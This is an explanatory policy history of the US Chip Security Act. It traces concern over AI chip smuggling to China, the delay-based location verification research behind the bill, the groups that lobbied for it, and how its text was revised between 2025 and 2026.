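BIS officials described smuggling as a serious problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called it "just a fact" and feared that the cases his agency caught were "just the tip of the iceberg", in remarks quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress in 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling", the Lokmat Times reported. Nvidia's Huang, by contrast, had claimed that there was no evidence of diversion.

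On June 12, 2025, Kessler testified before Huizenga's subcommittee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice for the hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), carried the subtitle "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race". Kessler defended a $303 million budget request, which he called the largest single investment in the agency's history. Some of the money would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

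Investigators had meanwhile begun hiding location trackers in the packaging of some servers when they suspected that the chips inside might go to China illegally, as Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* revealed in August 2025. The servers came from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) reports that some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller. Reuters' sources described a case from 2024, so officials were looking for ways to follow AI chips before Cotton introduced his bill.

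The Chip Security Act, however, would require something very different from a hidden tracker. Investigators put a tracker in a shipment they already suspect, to build a case against particular smugglers, and a smuggler who finds it can throw it away. Location verification would apply to every export-controlled AI chip and continue long after the packaging was gone, and the exporter would do most of the work. American investigators had used trackers on other goods for decades without Congress requiring manufacturers to build location checks into those goods.

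Concern about smuggling did not always lead to support for the bill either. Kessler wanted more agents. CSIS agreed that diversion was a serious problem but concluded that "hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement." It preferred more BIS staff, officers posted in countries that smugglers use, and voluntary verification for trusted companies. It doubted that location checks would reveal much about how a chip was used, since a chip in Singapore could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor over the internet.

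The White House came closest to endorsing the bill's method. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the Commerce Department and two White House offices to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips to make sure that the chips were not in countries of concern (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement*, 2025). *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal that any China hawk could support.

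CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists David Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio as the plan's three named authors. Sacks was at odds with the safety groups, so his name on the plan is good evidence that someone could favor location verification without sharing their fears.

The plan is weaker evidence about where the White House got the idea. It appeared eleven weeks after Cotton's bill, so it cannot have inspired him. Trump had ordered the plan in January, and the White House could have considered location checks before May, copied them from Congress or taken them from one of the many groups that sent in recommendations. IAPS says the plan reflected its recommendations. The White House only asked officials to explore the technology, while Cotton wanted to require it.

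The administration had a commercial motive for exploring it. In May 2025 the administration withdrew the Diffusion Rule, and Trump toured the Middle East to announce large chip deals, despite opposition from some people inside the government, Reuters reported. Selling more chips to the Gulf is easier to defend if the seller can show that the chips stayed there. Senator Tom Cotton's bill offered a similar bargain, since it would have officials recommend ways to loosen the controls each year for three years, according to his office.

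### Which groups campaigned for the bill

FDD Action is the clearest example of a hawkish group that lobbied for the Chip Security Act. In *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), it describes itself as working directly with policymakers for a foreign policy that "does damage to America's adversaries". Its *Action Alert* (2026), published on March 3, urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to vote for the bill, arguing that BIS could not keep up with smuggling unless companies had technology to detect and report it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had endorsed the bill on March 2.

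The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, was already following the issue before the bill existed. FDD's *Probing DeepSeek's Success, House Select Committee on China Opens Investigation into Nvidia* appeared on April 21, 2025, five days after the committee published its findings.

The Heritage Foundation's contribution came later, in May 2026, when Dorsey (2026) argued in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that Americans can track a pizza to their door but not the chips that will decide the AI race with China. Dorsey favored a method that measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and servers at known locations. A smuggler can delay the signal but cannot make it travel faster, so cheating only makes the chip look farther away or its location less certain, and either result could alert the exporter. IAPS had costed the same general design, which suggests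 that by 2026 conservatives concerned about China could argue for the bill using technical work that safety researchers had helped to develop.

Judged by public campaigning alone, safety groups started much earlier and worked harder on the technical case. Allegiance Strategies was lobbying on the Chip Security Act for the American Security Fund by spring 2025. On June 25, about six weeks after the House sponsors introduced the bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of highly advanced AI, urged the House Select Committee to support it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had published its explainer by September.

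That comparison understates the hawks' influence, because they did not depend on outside groups. Moolenaar chaired a committee himself, while a think tank has to ask a chair for a meeting. The hawks could also call on former officials who knew how export controls worked, so senators could get advice on chip policy from people without safety funding. David Feith, who had worked on technology and national security in Trump's White House, told the Senate Banking Committee in 2026 that the controls were important to American advantages over China (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*).

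### Why the advocates talked about China

In its explainer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted Cotton, warned about Chinese missiles, and compared selling AI chips to China with selling it F-35 fighters. It estimated that smugglers had moved 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, and said that the United States held 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity against China's 15 percent. It also said that Chinese companies wanted about 1.8 million H20s a year, while Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips. It promised that location verification would let American companies export more.

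FDD Action's alert made most of the same points. Both groups cited the smuggling of more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, said that BIS lacked the capacity to stop it, and argued that China was behind because it could not get enough chips. The two documents were hard to tell apart by their arguments, even though only one of the groups was founded to reduce the risk of human extinction.

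Some of the Action Fund's evidence is a poor match for the Chip Security Act. Its example of American technology helping China's hypersonic missile program involved a company's chip software, which the Act would not track. The example is useful for alarming a Republican senator about the Chinese military, but it does little to show that checking a chip's location would work.

One reply is that advocates choose arguments to suit their audience, and speculation about machines escaping human control would have done little to win over Cotton. The Action Fund may also have believed what it said about China.

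If the advocates had changed what the sponsors wanted, the sponsors would probably have talked about loss of control at least occasionally. Instead, Huizenga spoke of an "AI arms race against the Chinese Communist Party" at the 2026 hearing covered by the Lokmat Times, and Cotton introduced his bill as protection against "adversaries like Communist China". The advocates adopted the hawks' arguments much more than the hawks adopted theirs. But the advocates could have fully adopted the hawks' goals and still designed the bill's provisions, so this evidence bears on the bill's purpose and hardly at all on its contents.

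### Safety funding behind the earlier controls

The main objection to this case is that the hawks' agenda may not have been independent of safety funding. Matheny and Buchanan had come to the Biden White House from the Georgetown center, which Open Philanthropy funded. If safety money helped produce the October 2022 rules, it also helped create the smuggling problem that the hawks were reacting to in 2025 and that the Chip Security Act is supposed to solve.

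The objection has some force, but *Beat China* weakens it. Cotton already wanted to cut China off from advanced chips before Matheny and Buchanan were in a position to write rules for Biden. The chapter on semiconductors cites the Congressional Research Service, industry sources and the press, but nothing from the Georgetown center. The center had been publishing on China's chip industry by then, so Cotton's staff could have absorbed its ideas without citing them. The Huawei and SMIC restrictions are harder to explain that way, because they came from the first Trump administration, which had its own long quarrel with Chinese technology companies.

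The 2022 rules did differ from Cotton's proposal. He wanted to deny China cutting-edge chips of every kind, largely to hold back its economy and military, while BIS concentrated on the processors that train large AI models and the supercomputers that house them. People who believed early that computing power would determine progress in AI had an obvious reason to focus on that hardware, and the Georgetown center employed several of them. Without them, a hawkish administration might have imposed a less targeted ban or kept blacklisting Chinese companies one at a time.

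## Where the idea of checking a chip's location came from

Tom Cotton's 2025 bill would require a way to locate chips after they are sold, which his staff had not proposed in 2021. Between those years, a small group of researchers, many of them working on AI safety, published papers on how to do it. They took the method from computer security, where engineers had long used it to verify a server's location. The papers' dates show who first publicly proposed using it for AI chips, but they are weaker evidence of who brought the idea to Congress.

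### How the check works

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message very quickly must be close to the sender. To check where a chip is, a trusted server at a known location, which researchers call a landmark, sends it a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the result back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce. The number is different every time, so an earlier reply can't be reused.

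The time a message takes to travel from a server to a chip and back limits how far apart they can be. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 150 km between them. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

Suppose a company has a license to send a chip to a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and officials use a server in Singapore to check that nobody has sent it on to southern China.

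| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply at the speed of light | Fastest reply over straight fiber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuala Lumpur | about 315 km | 2.1 milliseconds | 3.2 milliseconds |
| Near Hong Kong | about 2,600 km | 17.3 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds |

In practice, a reply from Kuala Lumpur would take somewhat longer than 3 milliseconds, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. If it took 6 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 900 km from Singapore, even if the signal had traveled at the full speed of light. The chip could be in Malaysia, Singapore or western Indonesia, but not in Hong Kong.

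In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in May 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne worked through examples using measured delays between data centers. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, one way. At the speed signals travel through fiber, the sender could be no more than 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. A slower reply is harder to interpret. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which would allow a distance of up to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is about 1,400 km away. A chip in Shanghai would therefore fail to prove that it was outside China, but a chip in Japan with a very bad connection would fail too. Failing the check is a reason to investigate and does not prove smuggling.

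If officials instead assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo reply would allow a distance of 1,400 km and no longer rule out China, so they would need a server closer to Tokyo. The vacuum figure is safer because no signal can travel faster, but Brass and Aarne's trials suggested that chips might then fail to prove their location more than half the time. Internet routes can be very indirect. In their data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far.

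An unsigned design paper that builds on the IAPS work and has the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that each server take about 20 measurements and use the fastest. Congestion can only delay replies, so the fastest one gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be. Several servers can then narrow down the area. The design would flag a chip only after a consistent pattern over hours or days, to avoid accusing honest owners.

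GPS is accurate to within a few meters in good conditions, but its signals often do not reach the inside of a data center, and Brass and Aarne considered it too easy to fake. Delay measurements are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the number of servers nearby. That is often enough to identify the country, though less reliably near a border.

The method has other limits. A chip can respond only while it is running and connected. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and they propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead. They have tested this only on a small scale. Brass and Aarne accepted that a determined and well-equipped government could probably defeat the check, but they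 compared it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

### Earlier work on locating servers

Computer scientists were publishing methods for locating internet hosts by 2001, more than twenty years before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018), from APNIC, which manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes a system with nearly all the parts of a chip location check. A web browser contacts a manager, which has a network of verifiers measure delays to a server and look for evidence that the server is in a particular region. The system was meant to help users spot impostor websites and confirm that data stayed in the intended country.

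Brass and Aarne wrote that researchers had developed most location-checking schemes of this kind to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad to save money. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already use ping measurements to check where data is. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told the publication that the problem of confirming that the replies were genuine was "solvable with authenticated network connectivity".

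Safety researchers therefore contributed by applying an existing technique to AI chips. They had to show that the chips already had suitable keys, that a rough location would be good enough for export enforcement, and that a government could afford the servers. Engineers working on website fraud had no reason to do this work, though it required no scientific breakthrough.

### Papers on controlling chips, 2021 to 2025

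The broader idea of building export enforcement into hardware is also older than the main safety papers. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which cites earlier work in its notes. The oldest item is a December 2021 paper on digital export controls by William Reinsch and Emily Benson of CSIS, which is not an AI safety group.

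By 2023 several researchers were writing about AI chips specifically. Yonadav Shavit and another researcher, Baker, each suggested a central register of chips. Brass and Aarne later wanted to combine such a register with location checks. In October 2023 Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird of IAPS published a study of how smugglers might get AI chips into China, and Grunewald and Tim Fist published another at CNAS the same month.

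BIS was looking for technical solutions too. In October 2023 it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models "with capabilities of concern". BIS might then exempt chips with such hardware from some export controls. The request came before the two reports that did most to develop the idea, so safety researchers did not have to persuade reluctant officials to consider it. But limiting training is a typical aim of compute governance, so the officials may already have been reading or talking to people in the field.

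CNAS published the first of the two reports, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), on January 8, 2024, and announced it as a collaboration with IAPS (CNAS 2024). Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-center chip, which would stop the chip from working unless it had current software and, where required, a valid operating license. They estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this. They wanted the White House to set up a working group on it by executive order, and the Commerce Department to reward cooperative chip companies with better access to export markets. CNAS's published summary does not list a funder.

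Aarne, Fist and Withers saw export enforcement as only the first use of the hardware. Later it could also help enforce international agreements on AI, for example by letting developers prove how much computation they had used to train a model. Fist was more explicit about safety in an interview with Wired, saying that the regulator could allow a developer to deploy a model only if it scored above a certain threshold on a test, "let's say for safety" (Knight 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

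The second report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, followed ten days later. It was probably a response to BIS's request, since its title refers to "technical solutions" that would exempt chips from two named export classifications. According to CNAS, it introduced the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and discussed two of them. One limits how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that a buyer cannot combine them into a cluster big enough to train a leading model. The other gives a chip a license that runs out with use. Open Philanthropy funded RAND, though that does not establish who paid for this report.

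In May 2024 Brass and Aarne published the IAPS paper, the most important one for the Chip Security Act. They recommended that chip companies start experimenting with delay-based checks on the chips at highest risk of smuggling. They argued that confirming a chip is not in a restricted country is easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and wrote that the easier check was "probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible". They named no funder, but according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, Aarne had earlier worked on compute governance at Rethink Priorities, a research organization with roots in effective altruism.

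The IAPS paper also shows that safety researchers hoped to do more than catch smugglers. If regulators could locate chips precisely enough, they might notice a large cluster in one place and estimate the size of the model its owner was training. They could also slow or disable a chip that failed to verify its location. A law that only required checking which country a chip was in would provide little of this.

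In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved language directing the Commerce Department to report on "on-chip mechanisms for export control". The committee asked only whether they were feasible. CNAS had introduced the concept of "on-chip governance mechanisms" six months earlier. The similar wording suggests that someone on the committee's staff had learned of the idea from CNAS or from people who had read its report, although "on-chip" is also an ordinary engineering term. CNAS does not identify who requested the language.

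CNAS returned to the subject in December 2024 with the paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri whose notes mention the CSIS work. They described country-level location verification as a mechanism that policymakers could implement immediately. As an incentive, they suggested that Commerce could presume approval for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam if the chips could verify their location, and presume denial if they could not. Cotton's bill later raised a similar possibility of easier exports.

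According to the December paper's acknowledgments, Fathom and DALHAP Investments funded it through RAND, and Burga worked on it as an IAPS fellow. The funders' names alone do not show whether they cared about catastrophic AI risk. IAPS's involvement is a better reason to connect the paper with AI safety, but it accounts for only part of the paper's background, because Chilukuri ran CNAS's technology program and had come from Senator Michael Bennet's staff.

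Interest was also growing outside the think tanks. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited Brass's paper and offered to pay for a full prototype on Nvidia chips. It also said that recent US export controls suggested "ping times to nearby secure servers" as a way for data centers to show compliance, so regulators already knew of the method. Mulligan mentions another report from early 2025, co-authored by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that argued for a similar approach.

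*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper by CNAS and IAPS, was the last publication in this series and came out too late to inspire the bill. Mulligan described it as "upcoming" on May 19, 2025, after both versions of the Chip Security Act had been introduced. Sponsors could have seen a draft, but the paper mainly served as evidence for a bill that already existed. It estimated that smugglers had moved about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. IAPS's website lists the paper under Grunewald's name, and IAPS's summary doesn't name a funder.

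### Foster's proposal

Bill Foster, who co-led the House bill, is the strongest alternative to the think tanks as a source of the idea. He designed several computer chips in his earlier career as a particle physicist, and would have known without a think tank's help that signals take time to travel. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported Foster's plans for a bill on May 5, 2025, three days before Cotton introduced the Senate bill.

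Foster wanted to give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring chips to verify that they were where their licenses allowed. He also wanted rules that would prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster said Nvidia's chips already had much of the tracking technology, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a podcast in which Foster explained that data centers could verify their chips by cryptographic challenge, and linked the bill to smuggling reports that followed the news about DeepSeek.

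Foster's second goal closely resembles the operating licenses that CNAS had proposed sixteen months earlier. Foster also had contact with safety researchers. *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* records a talk at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Foster suggested there that owners of AI chips should regularly have to ask a body controlled by "the trusted democracies of the world" for permission to keep running them. Foster thought the first step was to check whether chips were where their owners said they were, and gave the example of a data center in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and found in order, but that was empty when inspectors returned.

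This makes Foster hard to assign to one side. Reuters quoted him warning that the Chinese military might use smuggled chips to design weapons or work on artificial general intelligence, "which is as immediate as nuclear technology". He also told Reuters that his office had received "enough input" to begin detailed talks with chip companies. The article does not identify who provided it.

Reuters asked Tim Fist to comment on the plan. By then Fist was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and had co-written three of the CNAS papers. Brass and Aarne had also thanked Fist for advice. Fist told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips had gone overseas, and that location checks would let it separate chips that had very likely not been smuggled from those that needed investigating. Fist was one of the main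 people developing and promoting the idea, but Reuters presented Fist as an outside expert and did not mention any role in writing Foster's bill.

The idea could also have come from industry. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and other chips in its data centers, for security reasons. A congressional aide who heard about this might have asked why Nvidia could not do the same. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to falsify the chips' location. An exporter would have to check chips owned by someone else, who might lie about where they are, which is the problem Brass and Aarne were trying to solve.

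### Whether it would work, and the cost

In their 2024 paper, Brass and Aarne thought a few dozen servers would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries. They expected each server to cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Three dozen would cost roughly $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which fits their estimate of less than $1 million to set up the system and run it for several years. Press accounts have sometimes given the $1 million as the cost of the firmware update alone.

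IAPS's later estimate, reported by Transformer, works out to much more, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, partly because it includes more servers, 100 to 500. According to the unsigned design paper, researchers achieved accuracy of about 100 km with 80 servers in Europe but needed 450 for similar accuracy in the United States.

Brass and Aarne left open whether chip companies or the government should run the checks. The $12.5 million would be a minor expense for Nvidia, but it would be about 4 percent of the budget BIS requested for fiscal 2026. BIS would also need staff to follow up on chips that failed, and the server estimates do not include the cost of that staff.

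Location checking has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips in at least one demonstration. Transformer reported that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that the government could rent much of the network. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also cited working H100 prototypes in its reply to the bill's industry critics. Neither identified who ran the tests or who paid for them. The call for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum shows that donors in that movement wanted to fund this kind of prototype, but it doesn't show whether they funded this one.

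A demonstration on cooperative hardware is also only a first step. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before any mandate. The Action Fund quoted the groups as wanting the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale", and replied that this was impossible if the groups also opposed deploying it. That is a fair objection to requiring worldwide testing, but a trial in two or three countries could have answered many of the industry's questions. IAPS itself later published a guide to verification methods that could be working "within a year", about twice the 180 days in the Senate bill.

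Nvidia's position changed. Reuters reported in early May 2025 that the company had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them. Later that month, Mulligan wrote that Nvidia had acknowledged it could feasibly develop a system to send limited data, including location.

By December 2025 Nvidia had built software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could do much of this. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as an optional program that uses the chips' security features, without GPS, to indicate which country they are in. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, that the software was "customer-installed" and monitored the health and inventory of a company's chips, but it did not formally confirm that the software could determine their location.

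Nvidia had a commercial reason to be careful, because Chinese buyers might not want a chip that reported its location to an American company. China's cybersecurity regulator had already questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software leaves the biggest enforcement problem unsolved, because a smuggler can choose not to install it.

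In March 2026, three months after news of Nvidia's software, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The association had a point that they were untested, since nobody had run a mandatory system on chips around the world. But "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because Nvidia, a leading member of the association, had developed a tool for finding out which country its chips were in.

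In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately answered technical questions about chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. As a sponsor, Foster would benefit from such an admission, so the quotation deserves some caution, but it is consistent with what Nvidia had acknowledged in 2025 and with the software it later built. Foster also planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a license to operate, so he was still pursuing the second goal from May 2025.

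### From the papers to the bill

No public document connects any of these papers to the person who drafted the Chip Security Act. IAPS, which says the bill incorporated its research, has not identified a staffer, a meeting or a passage it supplied. Reuters did not credit a paper in its account of Foster's plan, and neither did the Select Committee in its DeepSeek report.

The timing is consistent with IAPS's claim. Foster's plan became public a day less than a year after the IAPS paper, and the Select Committee made its recommendation four months after CNAS told policymakers that country-level checks were ready to implement. Anyone in Congress who searched for ways to track AI chips in early 2025 would have found these papers quickly. No sponsor had published a comparable proposal before the papers came out.

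The bill's wording is weaker evidence. It calls for a "location verification" mechanism, the term IAPS used in the title of its paper. But computer scientists had used the phrase since at least 2015 for delay-based location checks on the internet, so the bill's term could have come from engineers or from Foster's own reading.

The idea's most likely route to Cotton was through Moolenaar. Reuters reported on May 5 that Moolenaar supported location tracking and would meet members of the House and Senate that week to discuss possible legislation. Cotton introduced the Senate bill on May 8. The two chambers could have agreed on an approach at those meetings, although Cotton's text must have been nearly finished by then. If the Select Committee's staff had learned about location checks from CNAS or IAPS, Cotton could have adopted the idea without speaking to a safety researcher.

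The safety researchers' work therefore more likely than not reached the sponsors in some form. The researchers had published the most detailed version of the idea for AI chips, Fist was explaining it to reporters before the bill appeared, and Foster knew people in the field. But the sponsors took only a modest part of what the researchers wanted. CNAS and IAPS had described chips that could prove what they were being used to train or stop working without a license, while the bill's first requirement was to check whether a chip was still in the right country.

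## How the text of the Chip Security Act changed

Members of Congress rewrote the Chip Security Act heavily between May 2025 and June 2026. The original bill would have required the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days, and to study ways of checking what the chips were computing. The text offered for the fiscal 2027 defense bill would let companies use inspections or attestations instead of a signal from the chip, and it omits the study. Within about ten weeks of the bill's introduction, members had removed most of the provisions that would have helped a government oversee AI development.

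### Seven versions in fourteen months

Foster's plan of May 5, 2025, combined location checks with a ban on starting up unlicensed chips. The ban would be harder to implement, according to Reuters, but Foster thought it was time to discuss both with chip companies. The bills Cotton and Huizenga introduced later that month required only location verification.

The House bill required chips to be "outfitted with" security mechanisms that carried out the check. A mechanism could be almost anything in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure, and Cotton's bill has the same definition. Commerce could therefore have chosen from many methods, although "outfitted with" suggests something built into the product.

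The biggest rewrite came two months later, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15. An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. This one extended the main deadline to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", a phrase that could cover a guarded building or a visiting inspector. It also explicitly accepted on-site audits and company certifications.

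Huizenga offered nearly the same text for the House defense bill at the end of August, evidently before the sponsors had finished it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) is labeled "Discussion Draft" and still contains a question from the drafters, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" It also has question marks in place of the deadline for a yearly assessment. Commerce would have had two years to assess further security features but only one year to report the results to Congress.

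The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another substitute on March 26, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2026). The committee action reproduced by Congress Docket, a tracking site, lists the vote as 42 to 0, as does *UNANIMOUS*, by Bill Huizenga's office. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. Both may be right. A meeting summary by Govly notes that the committee postponed recorded votes, so members probably approved the bill by voice and later confirmed the result in a roll call.

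Huizenga revised the Chip Security Act again for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. The table compares the main versions.

| | Bills of May 2025 | Drafts of July and August 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips covered | AI chips and computers in listed export categories | Same categories, but Commerce can limit them to AI data-center products | Advanced AI chips | Data-center AI chips, excluding central processors and network switches |
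| What counts as verification | Any mechanism that carries out location verification | Audits, company certifications, signals from the chip or other reliable methods | Audits, attestations, location signals and other methods | Same, and Commerce can vary the method by region and company |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, within the limits of Commerce's own recommendations |
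| Duty to report diversion | License holders must report credible information | Same | Commerce must require a report when a check cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
| Further security features | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require improvements it identifies, from a narrower study | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
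| Government powers | Check locations, keep a record, demand data from license holders | Same, plus a power to waive the Act | Keep a record and demand data from companies without licenses too | Same, plus a waiver with stricter conditions |

The committee's version made the reporting duty stricter, and the June amendment then made it optional. Under the original bills, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information that a chip had gone astray, so a company that never looked would have had little to report. The committee's version would have required a report if a check still failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted, according to a passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June amendment provides only that Commerce's rule "may include" this requirement.

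Both 2026 versions also narrowed what the checks have to detect. The 2025 texts covered chips that stayed in the authorized country but went to an unauthorized user. The later versions concentrate on chips diverted to a "destination of concern", which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. If a licensed Malaysian company quietly passed its servers to another Malaysian company, the transfer might not trigger a report. The narrower check is easier to carry out. IAPS had recommended a similar test in 2024, but chip companies had just as much reason to want the change.

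Huizenga's June amendment gave Commerce even more discretion. The committee's version had called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment required it only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce itself would make within 210 days. Commerce would propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If officials disliked location signals, they could recommend audits alone and write the rules accordingly.

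Of all the changes, this one comes closest to what the chip industry's trade groups requested in July 2025, which was a feasibility review before any mandate. The June amendment requires a study of costs first, then recommendations that are "technically feasible" and "cost-effective" and that protect American technology leadership. The trade groups did not get everything, because the amendment kept the one-year deadline for a final rule.

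In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga also acknowledged that the bill had benefited from the administration's "technical assistance and industry feedback". He did not mention safety groups, although a Republican sponsor would have had little to gain from thanking them. He also did not say which changes came from companies and which from officials.

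### What happened to the start-up restriction

No version of the bill mandated Foster's idea of preventing unlicensed chips from starting. The House bill of May 2025 came closest. It told Commerce to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could have included slowing them or shutting them down. If Commerce had found such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on exported chips within two years of completing the study, so Foster's idea could still have become mandatory.

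The House drafters removed that possibility in the summer of 2025. The August amendment does not include the study. Both the House's July draft and the August amendment state that the Act does not direct Commerce to require anything that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in permitted places). That language was still in the text in June 2026.

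Nvidia had the clearest interest in this clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's public demand, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Both the clause and the demand concern kill switches, which is good evidence that the clause addressed Nvidia's complaint. It does not show that Nvidia's lobbyists supplied the wording, since security specialists and foreign buyers had the same worry.

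The Action Fund agreed with Nvidia on this point. It wrote "Neither do we" beneath the slogan and said that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the clause, which prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to install kill switches but does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them under another power. The June amendment separately preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law, and none of the texts specifically bans backdoors.

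The Action Fund, the best-known safety group campaigning for the Act, publicly praised a clause that ruled out chips that stop working without a valid license. This is surprising because safety researchers had proposed such chips, one of the field's more ambitious ideas. The group may have disagreed with the researchers, or it may have given up an unpopular idea to save the rest of the bill.

China hawks lost something here too, because a chip that will not run in Shenzhen would be far more useful against smuggling than one that only reports that it is there. Foster still backed the weaker bill. If the safety advocates or the hawks had controlled the text, it is hard to see why they would have given up the stronger measure so early, unless they thought they could not pass the bill otherwise.

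### Inspections and company attestations

The July 2025 draft offered companies ways to comply without any signal from a chip. They could arrange periodic audits or inventories at the approved data center. An American company could also certify that it could account for all its chips, if Commerce accepted its assurance of continuous and secure control. Microsoft, for example, could have used this option for servers in its own data center in Malaysia, but a local reseller could not have.

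The June 2026 amendment extended the attestation option's control requirement to repair and disposal, which makes sense because a smuggler might divert a chip after declaring it broken. It also let Commerce accept attestations from any entity it considers reliable, including a foreign company. The amendment states the detailed control requirement only for American companies and their subsidiaries, so officials would have to decide what to require of foreign ones.

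The trade associations had asked for relief on this point, arguing that compliance was impossible because "many data centers operate in an 'air-gapped' environment", with no connection to outside networks. The Action Fund responded to this objection by citing audits and company certifications. An inspector can still count chips that are offline. The Action Fund had also praised the bill in an earlier explainer for not requiring a specific technology.

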